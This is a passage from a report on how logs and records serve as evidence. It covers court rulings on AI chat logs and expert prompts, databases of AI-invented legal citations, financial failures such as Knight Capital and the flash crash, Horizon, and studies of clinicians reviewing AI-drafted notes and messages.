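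Courts are also stricter about what goes into an AI tool than about what its user asks. Dorfman protected the conversations in *Tate Group* but ordered the plaintiff to disclose the case documents it had shared with ChatGPT, including confidential ones from the other side. A similar concern arose in Kansas when Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder containing the company's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files never left his own drive (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). On 2 December 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access was enough to break the court's confidentiality order. An upload history would not have revealed the breach, though a log of the files Codex opened might have. In this case, Tillman conceded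 that Codex had reviewed an expert's report.

### The expert's missing prompts

The Connecticut case differs from the others because the AI tool helped produce evidence. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert witness, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, had to report on a large collection of company documents. She testified that she had used "AI as a sieve." Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the documents that might be relevant, and she read those.

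Shell asked for the prompts. A prompt limited to documents showing that the company knew about flood risks, for example, could have excluded documents in which its engineers addressed those risks. Oreskes might then have reached an honest conclusion from an incomplete set, and readers could not have told from her report that documents were missing.

In August 2025 CLF told Shell that "no experimental prompts" had been stored. It also argued that Kaurov had used "search terms", not prompts. According to Dechert, the magistrate judge rejected that argument because Kaurov had used the word "prompts" in a sworn declaration. In May 2026 the judge ordered CLF to disclose any prompts or queries, or to swear that none existed, and warned that it could face sanctions if a sworn denial turned out to be false.

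On 20 November Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order and gave CLF until 18 December to comply. Summaries from the summer of 2026 still describe the order as on hold, but it no longer is. According to *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026), the judge also added a second reason for the order. Federal rules require an expert's report to include the basis for her opinions, and the prompts that determined which documents she saw are part of that basis.

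The ruling may come too late for this case, because Shell cannot examine prompts that nobody saved. CLF's position also differs considerably from Harp's. CLF and Shell's 2024 agreement on which expert materials to exchange did not mention AI. The ruling will matter more for experts hired from now on, who have clear notice to save their prompts.

Twigger writes that every AI ruling she has covered depends on "who is at the keyboard, and why." The "why" explains more of these results than the "who." Courts have mostly protected chats in which someone prepared for a lawsuit, and ordered disclosure when the AI tool helped produce what a witness would tell the court, with *Heppner* as the main exception.

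### The order to preserve users' chats

OpenAI keeps its own copy of a conversation, which can outlast the user's. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to reproduce their articles might be especially likely to delete the evidence.

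OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to hundreds of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. Many had discussed their health, money or relationships believing they could erase the conversation. The order did not cover customers on the Enterprise plan or those with agreements that OpenAI would store nothing, so the loss of privacy mostly affected ordinary users. One user asked to intervene and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang denied the request, reasoning that ordering a private company to keep data is not surveillance. A district judge upheld her order in June 2025.

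Wang was right that storing a chat is different from disclosing it, but stored chats can be stolen, and a court can later order their release. She later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld that order too, in January 2026.

OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to lift it. If it had still applied the following April, OpenAI would have had to keep Harp's conversations when he deleted his account, along with the deleted chats of every other ordinary user. A narrower rule requiring lawyers to save the chats they use for court filings would have preserved the same evidence with much less intrusion on other people's privacy.

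### The cases in Charlotin's database

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. *Gittemeier* was one of his entries, even though the court accepted that a person had made the errors. Some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

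The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He is probably partly right, but two other things could also explain the decline. First, cases take time to reach the database, so the third-quarter figure may still rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its entries dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Second, courts may be missing more errors, now that many are false quotations from real cases, as in *Fletcher*.

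*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn's Stanford analysis of the database, covers 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms and public offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

The 90% figure does not establish that lawyers in small firms are more prone to these errors, because Pfefferkorn did not compare it with small firms' share of court filings. Small firms handle much of the country's litigation. Large firms are also more likely to have someone who checks citations before filing, so their lawyers could receive just as many false answers from AI tools and still appear in the database less often. Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices rely on the tools partly because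 they have heavy caseloads and lack support staff.

People without lawyers are the largest group. In October 2026, Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries, including 885 that involved people without lawyers and 587 that involved a lawyer. For the British *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classified 64% of his 100 confirmed or suspected entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. He warns that these figures do not establish which group makes more errors.

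Courts rarely establish even which tool was involved. Pfefferkorn found a named tool in 34 of her 114 cases, or 30%. In Vaquill AI's larger and later database, 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers named one, or 20%, and nearly all the rest listed the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT was the most common name in both counts, which may only reflect how many people use it. Judges have little reason to find out which tool was used, because they can punish a false citation without knowing. With so few tools identified, the database is of little help to a lawyer choosing between them.

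### Caught errors and error rates

A case enters the database only after someone notices an error and a court writes about it. In Pfefferkorn's cases, opposing lawyers or the courts themselves found the errors by checking the filings, much as Mooty did when he looked up Harp's four quotations. Logs came up later, if at all, when a judge wanted to know how an error had happened.

Even this simple check often fails. The ABA Journal describes an appeal in which the opposing lawyers apparently did not learn of the invented citations until the court raised them. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's cases, which did not exist. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case in Charlotin's database, the other side had no lawyer, so the court had to find the three invented cases itself. Busy judges presumably miss some invented citations.

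Citations are also unusually easy to check, because anyone with access to a legal research service can look up a published case by its name or number. If an AI tool left an important email out of a summary of the client's own files, the opposing lawyer could not discover the omission by reading the brief. Such errors could be common and still rarely appear in the database.

Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered." This is fair for published decisions, which are few compared with the vast number of court filings. But the number of decisions does not show how often AI puts errors into filings, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many false statements in them go unnoticed.

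To measure an error rate, researchers have to choose the questions in advance and check every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that did this for AI research tools sold to lawyers and found false or unsupported material in 17% to 33% of their answers. Those tools are now out of date, and the figure is for answers that no lawyer had yet checked. To find the rate in filed briefs, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample, including briefs that nobody had complained about.

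## Financial failures and the logs behind them

Financial regulators who investigate a failed trading system have to explain what the software did, unlike judges dealing with false citations. Their best case files are more than ten years old and concern software that followed fixed rules. But the investigators asked the same questions that someone investigating an AI system would ask: which version was running, what it did and when, and who could have stopped it.

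### One server out of eight

Knight Capital was an American broker-dealer that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

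The fault was in a program called SMARS, which sent customers' orders to the exchanges. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, SMARS could split this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send them out until it had bought the full amount. An old feature called Power Peg once did this, stopping when a counter showed that the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

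In 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing it on 27 July. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure that required it.

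When the programme started on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer tracked how many shares it had bought. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

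While trying to find the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the flag then activated Power Peg on those as well.

A list of the code actually running on each server would have pointed them to the eighth server. An AI vendor's change log could mislead an investigator in a similar case, because it would give the date of an update but not show that one server had not received it.

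### The 97 emails

Knight's own systems had sent staff 97 automated warning emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails, which began at about 8:01 that morning, mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled." The missed server had caused these errors too, in a separate set of orders meant for pre-market trading.

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to diagnose the fault. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the disaster, which is probably right but easier to say in hindsight. The emails would have been harder to notice if staff received many similar ones on a normal day, and the SEC does not say how many they received.

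Senior staff saw that something was wrong when the market opened. A monitoring screen showed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the screen did not display the limit and nothing in the software enforced it. The screen also lagged in heavy trading, which made its figures inaccurate. The account collected unmatched trades from several sources, so it was hard to tell where these had come from. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had short positions of about $3.15 billion.

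The emails were useful evidence for the SEC's investigators. To prevent the loss, Knight needed software that turned such messages into an alarm, or that cut SMARS off from the market when an account passed its limit.

### The chief executive's certificate

An SEC rule requires the chief executive of a firm like Knight to certify every year that its risk controls comply with the rule. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The wording was a drafting mistake that the chief executive did not notice. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report that contained a similar mistake.

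The correct wording would also have been false, because the SEC found that the controls did not comply. Knight's written description of its controls was so incomplete that reviewers spent much of their time filling gaps before they could evaluate the controls. None of the reviews covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. As with the lawyers' certificates, the signatures identified who was responsible but were poor evidence that anyone had checked the right things. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

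Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC described this earlier loss in its file on the larger one. Many failures of that size presumably never reach a public file, so we cannot learn from the famous disasters how often automated systems fail or which causes are most common.

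### Reconstructing the flash crash

The evidence about the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was spread across the whole American stock market, whereas Knight's records were all in one firm. Share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered soon afterwards. More than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds fell by over 60%, and some shares that had traded at $30 or more moments earlier sold for a penny or less.

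Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated the fall in prices on 6 May 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their final ones to 30 September. In May they could describe the fall but not identify its cause.

Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn from the market. To test this, the SEC's economists needed the order books for thousands of stocks. An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes the records they had to work with:

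| Source | What it held | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trading records requested from each broker | Completed trades and customers' names | The time of each trade, and all orders that did not lead to one |
| Daily clearing reports | Number and volume of trades, by clearing firm | Times, customers and orders |
| FINRA's audit trail | Orders and trades reported by its members | Activity on exchanges, many orders from market makers, and customers' identities |
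| Exchanges' own audit trails | Orders on that exchange | A common format, and customers' identities |

When the economists combined these sources, they could not reliably remove duplicates. An order that a broker passes to an exchange can appear in both the broker's and the exchange's records, and it is hard to tell one order recorded twice from two similar orders. The economists also could not put events from different sources in the right sequence.

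In the end, they built the order books from detailed data that four exchanges could supply. The data came to more than 5.3 billion records, and even a small change in how they combined it took a long time to test. The work took nearly five months and covered an estimated 90% of the day's activity.

CFTC staff had a simpler job because they were studying a single futures contract based on the S&P 500 index, and they finished a detailed analysis by early July. Once both sets of order books were ready, investigators compared them and found that offers to buy had dried up in the futures contract before they did in the shares. This sequence doesn't prove that the futures market caused the crash in shares, but it makes it much less likely that the shares caused the crash in futures.

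Small clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events in two logs. Suppose one firm's log shows that it cancelled an order at 14:45:28, and another firm's log shows a sale 60 milliseconds later. If each clock may be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds in either direction, the sale could have happened up to 40 milliseconds before the cancellation. An investigator can be sure of the order only if the recorded times are more than 100 milliseconds apart. A hospital comparing an AI tool's log with its pharmacy records could have the same problem, with errors of minutes, if nobody had synchronised the two systems.

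### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of all orders in US shares and options. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes uniform 'audit trail'*, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said regulators would get in real time most of the data needed to reconstruct such an event, and the rest in days instead of weeks.

The final rule, known as Rule 613, appeared in the Federal Register on 1 August 2012, the day of Knight's failure. The SEC had dropped real-time reporting after industry objections and set the reporting deadline at 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Reports filed on that timetable can help an investigator reconstruct a failure like Knight's, but they arrive too late to stop it.

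The system links reports from different firms. Brokers report when they receive, pass on, change or cancel an order, and exchanges report when they carry one out. Each report includes the firm's own identifier for the order, and the system joins these identifiers into a chain. If a broker sends an order to a second firm, which splits it between two exchanges, a regulator can trace all the pieces back to the original order.

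FINRA's older audit trail often failed at this step. One firm would report sending an order that another firm never reported receiving, and neither had to correct the mismatch. In the winter of 2011–12, about 0.5% of each day's reportable events stayed unmatched, according to FINRA figures in the SEC's 2012 document. An investigator cannot assume these events are unimportant.

Like the order ticket in the bond example, even a complete chain shows what a broker ordered but not what an AI tool told the broker beforehand.

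The system took 14 years to build. The exchanges told the SEC in July 2024 that it was fully in place. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares the estimated running cost of about $55.8 million a year with a 2025 budget of more than $248 million and a 2026 budget of about $156 million. Much of the overrun came from the volume of data. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

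The customer data was controversial for a different reason. The SEC wanted to identify customers to catch people who spread illegal trades across several brokers, but this meant building a central file on millions of investors, most of whom had done nothing wrong. The SEC first excused the exchanges from collecting Social Security numbers, then names and addresses, and in January 2026 let them delete the customer details they already held. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across brokers through a coded identifier, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

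This is a sensible compromise. Investigators mainly need the times and sizes of orders to reconstruct a market crash. They also need names when they investigate insider trading, but only for a few suspects, and they can accept some delay in getting them.

Cuts to the retention period are riskier. In March 2026 the SEC approved cost savings that included keeping some data for less time, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* explains that the system's operator had asked for permission to delete data older than three years, and some options quotes after six months. The operator expected to save between $23.5 million and $32 million. It argued that regulators would not miss the old data, which is probably true for a crash noticed the same day but less certain for a fraud that takes years to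 come to light.

The SEC now wants to take over the system. Its chairman told the exchanges in an August letter that he had asked staff to draft the change (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). On 20 November the SEC formally proposed rescinding Rule 613 (Newsroom America, 2026, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*).

The audit trail would continue, despite the word "rescinding." Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes a proposal under which brokers and exchanges would send largely the same data directly to the SEC or an organisation it chose, and Congress would pay for the system. Firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, as in the example above, and keep the synchronisation logs for at least three years. The public can comment until 25 January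 2027, and Atkins does not expect the transition to finish before late 2027.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The flash crash investigators had trouble combining their records but had little reason to think the records were false. In Britain, hundreds of people went to court over computer records that were unreliable, but they could not get the evidence to prove it.

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually blamed the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with the system.

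In the civil case *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Some transactions they could insert would have looked like the branch's own. These would have been false when first recorded, like an entry made under a colleague's login, so tamper-evident storage would not have exposed them.

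Fujitsu also held more detailed audit data than sub-postmasters could see in their branches, but the Post Office often prosecuted people without obtaining it. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Better logs would not have helped these defendants unless someone had been obliged to retrieve and disclose them.

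Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This made the sub-postmasters' position worse, because they had to point to a fault while the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could reveal one.

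The reason for the repeal was that proving every computer works would be slow and expensive, and in most cases nobody seriously doubts the record. But the presumption is fair only if the other side can get the information it needs to challenge it. The presumption also fits generative AI badly, because a language model can produce a fake quotation while the software is working as its developer built it. Evidence that the computer was working properly would be of very little help to a court in deciding whether its output was true.

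In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption.

### Messages on personal phones

The Horizon defendants needed records that other people held. In another group of cases, financial firms had no record of some of their own employees' business conversations. Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep their business communications, but bankers and traders had got used to discussing business over WhatsApp and text message on their own phones, and their firms did not store those messages. Many of these employees were senior, and some were supervisors who were supposed to enforce the rule.

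In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's securities business $125 million for this. In September 2022 another 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in total, and further settlements followed.

Critics objected that the SEC punished firms for missing records without showing that any customer had lost money. The criticism is fair about the size of the fines, since many of the messages were probably harmless. But harm is hard to prove when the messages that might show it are missing. JPMorgan admitted that it had often responded to the SEC's document requests in other investigations without searching employees' phones, so the missing messages had already affected cases unrelated to record-keeping.

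An employee can avoid an AI log just as easily. If a bank's approved AI tool saves every prompt but is slow or refuses useful requests, a banker can use a chatbot on her own phone instead, and the bank's log will look complete even though that exchange is missing.

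## What clinical logs and safety reports show

Doctors do much of their work in one program, the electronic health record, so they leave a fuller trail than a banker who uses a chatbot on her phone. Hospitals keep the program's audit logs partly to comply with HIPAA, but researchers and lawyers also use them.

Clinical logs can be detailed. The magazine Contemporary OB/GYN describes a surgery department that used them to study how residents, doctors still in specialist training, prepared for operations. The researchers could tell which residents opened a patient's CT scan, whether they looked at the images or only the written report, and how many images they viewed and for how long. A hospital could use the same kind of data to find out whether a doctor opened the patient's medication list before signing an AI-drafted summary.

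### How accurate the logs are

Audit logs record the times of simple events fairly reliably. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers timed 101 clinic visits and compared their notes with the log. The typical difference was small for events such as a doctor logging in or out, but it was much larger in some visits. The observers recorded the doctor's log-in at only about three-quarters of the visits, so the comparison leaves out the rest.

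Durations are harder to measure, because the software detects clicks and keystrokes but not attention. If a page stays open for ten minutes, the doctor may be reading it or have left the room. Software companies set a rule for when a user counts as active. Epic, a major supplier of health record software, uses a threshold of five seconds without activity, according to the review *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*. If a doctor spends 20 seconds reading a dense paragraph without touching the mouse, the software may count only part of that time. Of the 58 studies in the review that measured active use, 24 did not explain how they defined it.

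The logs also miss work away from the screen. They probably underestimate the time emergency doctors spend on each patient, according to *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, since a doctor performing a procedure isn't using the computer. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* reports that suppliers differ in how much detail their systems store. An investigator comparing two hospitals' reviewing times would first have to check that their software measures the same thing.

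### Audit logs in malpractice cases

Lawyers mostly use audit logs to find out whether someone altered a chart. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* recounts *Buchanan v. Metrolina Medical Associates*, in which a patient with chest pressure went home from an emergency department with an antibiotic and died the next day of a blood clot in the lung. At trial, log data showed that the doctor had gone back into the chart after the death and written that the patient had declined an electrocardiogram.

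In *Miller v. Sauberman*, a New York case, the patient's lawyers had three versions of the same entry about bed sores. One had "No" ticked, another had both "Yes" and "No", and the third had neither. The patient asked for the audit trail to find out who had changed the entry and when. Ganfer Shore (2019), a law firm, quotes a ruling, apparently from this case, that he was entitled to the data for a limited period. The firm says courts order audit trails when the timing of treatment matters or when the records contain gaps or contradictions.

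Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case* describes a 2017 order that required a hospital group to hand over its audit trail and let the plaintiff inspect its record system on site. Hospitals still resist handing over audit trails. In a 2025 New York court dispute, the defendants objected that the plaintiffs had not shown how an audit trail was relevant to their claims, and the plaintiffs replied that the records were full of omissions and inconsistencies.

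None of these cases involved an AI draft. In a case that did, the usual grounds for an order could be difficult to meet, because an AI-written note can leave out a symptom and still be tidy and consistent, so the patient would have no visible gap to show the judge. The family in the apixaban case would be in a better position, because the hospital's prescriptions would contradict the discharge summary.

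### Planted errors in patient messages

Audit logs can show that a doctor opened a draft, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake in it. To test that, researchers can plant the mistakes themselves. Biro and colleagues did so in 2025, in a simulation described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. They asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

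- a misspelled drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. Five noticed the problem with the child's diagnosis. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

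These figures also imply that, for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft and still left the mistake in. A hospital that treated every edited message as checked would have counted those doctors as careful reviewers. In a survey afterwards, 90% of participants said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made the doctors less watchful. That is plausible, but the doctors were also answering invented patients, who could not be harmed. Four errors are also too few to show which kinds of error people miss most.

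Doctors in real clinics appear much less willing to send AI drafts as they are. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers three pilots in which clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts they received. In one pilot, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

The difference arises partly because Biro's participants had to work from the drafts, whereas clinicians in the pilots could ignore a draft and write their own reply. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what happens once a doctor has decided to use a draft. The pilots do not show how many faulty drafts reached patients, because nobody had planted errors to count. Clinicians may also come to rely on the drafts more over time. In the pilot with the 2.6% figure, overall use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at a later follow-up, although by then the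 group included nurses as well as doctors.

A hospital could plant errors in its own system to test whether staff catch them, as long as it stopped the faulty messages before they reached patients. Axon's planted sentences about squirrels are a crude version of this test, because an officer can spot them without checking anything else in the report.

### How much doctors edit AI-written notes

Several hospitals have compared AI drafts of visit notes with the versions that doctors signed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who produced 7,545 notes in two months of 2024 using an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note.

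The company that supplied the tool could provide editing data for only 960 individual notes. In the median note, the doctor changed 9% of the words, and doctors left 143 notes (15%) unedited. The amount of editing varied widely between doctors, with one changing 1.9% of the words on average and another changing 69.3%.

The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18% and invented statements in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%) they found an error that could have seriously harmed the patient if nobody had corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error that serious. The true figure could be higher, because the doctors rated drafts of their own notes, and a doctor who overlooks an omission when signing may overlook it when rating too.

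The percentage of words changed is a poor measure of how well someone reviewed a note. If a 300-word draft gives the wrong dose of a drug, correcting the number changes about 0.3% of the note, while rewriting two sentences for style might change 10%. Taylor and colleagues more realistically propose watching for changes over time. If a doctor who used to edit most of her notes begins signing nearly all of them unedited, the hospital has a reason to look at those notes, though the tool may have improved.

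The content of doctors' edits is more informative. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 edited notes at the University of California, Irvine. They sorted the changes into 713 groups of sentences and gave each group one or more labels for its content. Forty per cent of the groups involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses. Only 7% involved tone or how certain the doctor sounded. One clinician replaced "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra with 500 mg.

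So these clinicians mostly edited for substance. But the sample contained only edited notes, so it cannot show how many others went through unread. It is also hard to tell from an edit why the clinician made it. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians gave legal and billing reasons as well as clinical ones. For example, a clinician might add a diagnosis to correct the AI or to satisfy an insurer.

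Doctors seem to add text to AI-drafted notes far more often than they remove it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, they added a median of 50 words per note and deleted none. This fits the evidence that AI notes contain more omissions than fabrications, but the word counts could also mean that doctors are failing to notice false statements.

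Human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to research cited in the review *For the record*. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to think of something that is not on the page.

The most complete evidence comes from studies that follow an AI system's advice into the signed record. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes one such study from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits. Clinicians kept 48 of these recommendations out of the final notes, but the other 67 (58%) appeared there. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious harm that the researchers attributed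 to the AI. A bad recommendation in a note therefore doesn't mean that the patient was harmed, and an investigator needs the patient's later history as well as the AI's advice.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna kept figures on how fast its doctors worked. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum made these figures public in 2023 after reviewing internal company records. Their story opened with Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and Cheryl Dopke, a Cigna medical director, had signed a letter saying the test was not "medically necessary".

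Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The letter implied that Dopke had done this. But according to ProPublica, a Cigna algorithm checked each test or procedure against a list of the conditions Cigna covered it for, and flagged the mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The algorithm followed fixed rules, like Knight Capital's trading software, and was not generative AI.

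In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One doctor working full time could have processed all of the claims in two and a half weeks. Dopke alone denied 121,000 claims in two months. At one minute each, these would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

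A doctor's signature on a denial letter looks the same whether she read the file for 20 minutes or approved the denial in a batch of 50, so Van Terheyden could see who was responsible for the decision but not how she had made it. The journalists found the doctors' case counts in monthly scorecards that Cigna used to track their speed. These productivity records also served as evidence about the quality of review.

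Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. In an interview with one of the reporters, broadcast by OPB, the interviewer cited Cigna as saying that the system gave medical directors more time for complex cases and that a denial should not cost patients extra if they used in-network providers. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

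The reply about faster payment is probably true of the claims the system approved, but it does not explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing a batch of 50 denials took ten seconds. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

Speed alone does not make a decision wrong. A few seconds may be enough for a claim with an obvious coding error, and an experienced doctor can safely approve a one-line reply about a repeat prescription almost as quickly. But van Terheyden's claim required reading his medical record. An outside doctor who did so found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few other denials were likely to be reviewed again, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

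Long viewing times are weaker evidence than very short ones. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that low rules out careful review of most claims. But a long viewing time doesn't show that the review was careful. In the apixaban example, nine minutes passed between the AI's draft and the junior doctor's signature. She might have spent them comparing the draft with the medication list, or she might have spent eight of them on the phone. An investigator would learn more from the log of other pages she opened, but still couldn't be sure she had thought about what was on them.

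### Safety reports on AI devices

Edit histories and scorecards cover one hospital or insurer at a time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on MAUDE, a database of medical device reports, to find faults that recur across many of them. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Health professionals and patients can also report problems.

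In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI-enabled devices to MAUDE and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Most of the reports involved two products, a system that identifies bacteria in patients' samples (319 reports) and a blood-glucose monitor for home use (275).

Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which the four most-reported product categories account for 776 reports, or 82% of the total. Even if the lower figure is right, a few products account for most of the reports, and the database contains very little about the rest. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar pattern in a different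 sample, in which all 489 reports came from 36 devices, about 5% of those studied.

A device may have many reports because it has more users or a manufacturer that reports more diligently, rather than because it is dangerous, and MAUDE does not record how often anyone uses a device. Even a device with few reports may be unsafe. One remote monitoring system had only two, but both described a failure to send an emergency alert to the right person.

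Many reports also lack basic facts:

| Field | Missing from reports on AI devices | Missing from device reports in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

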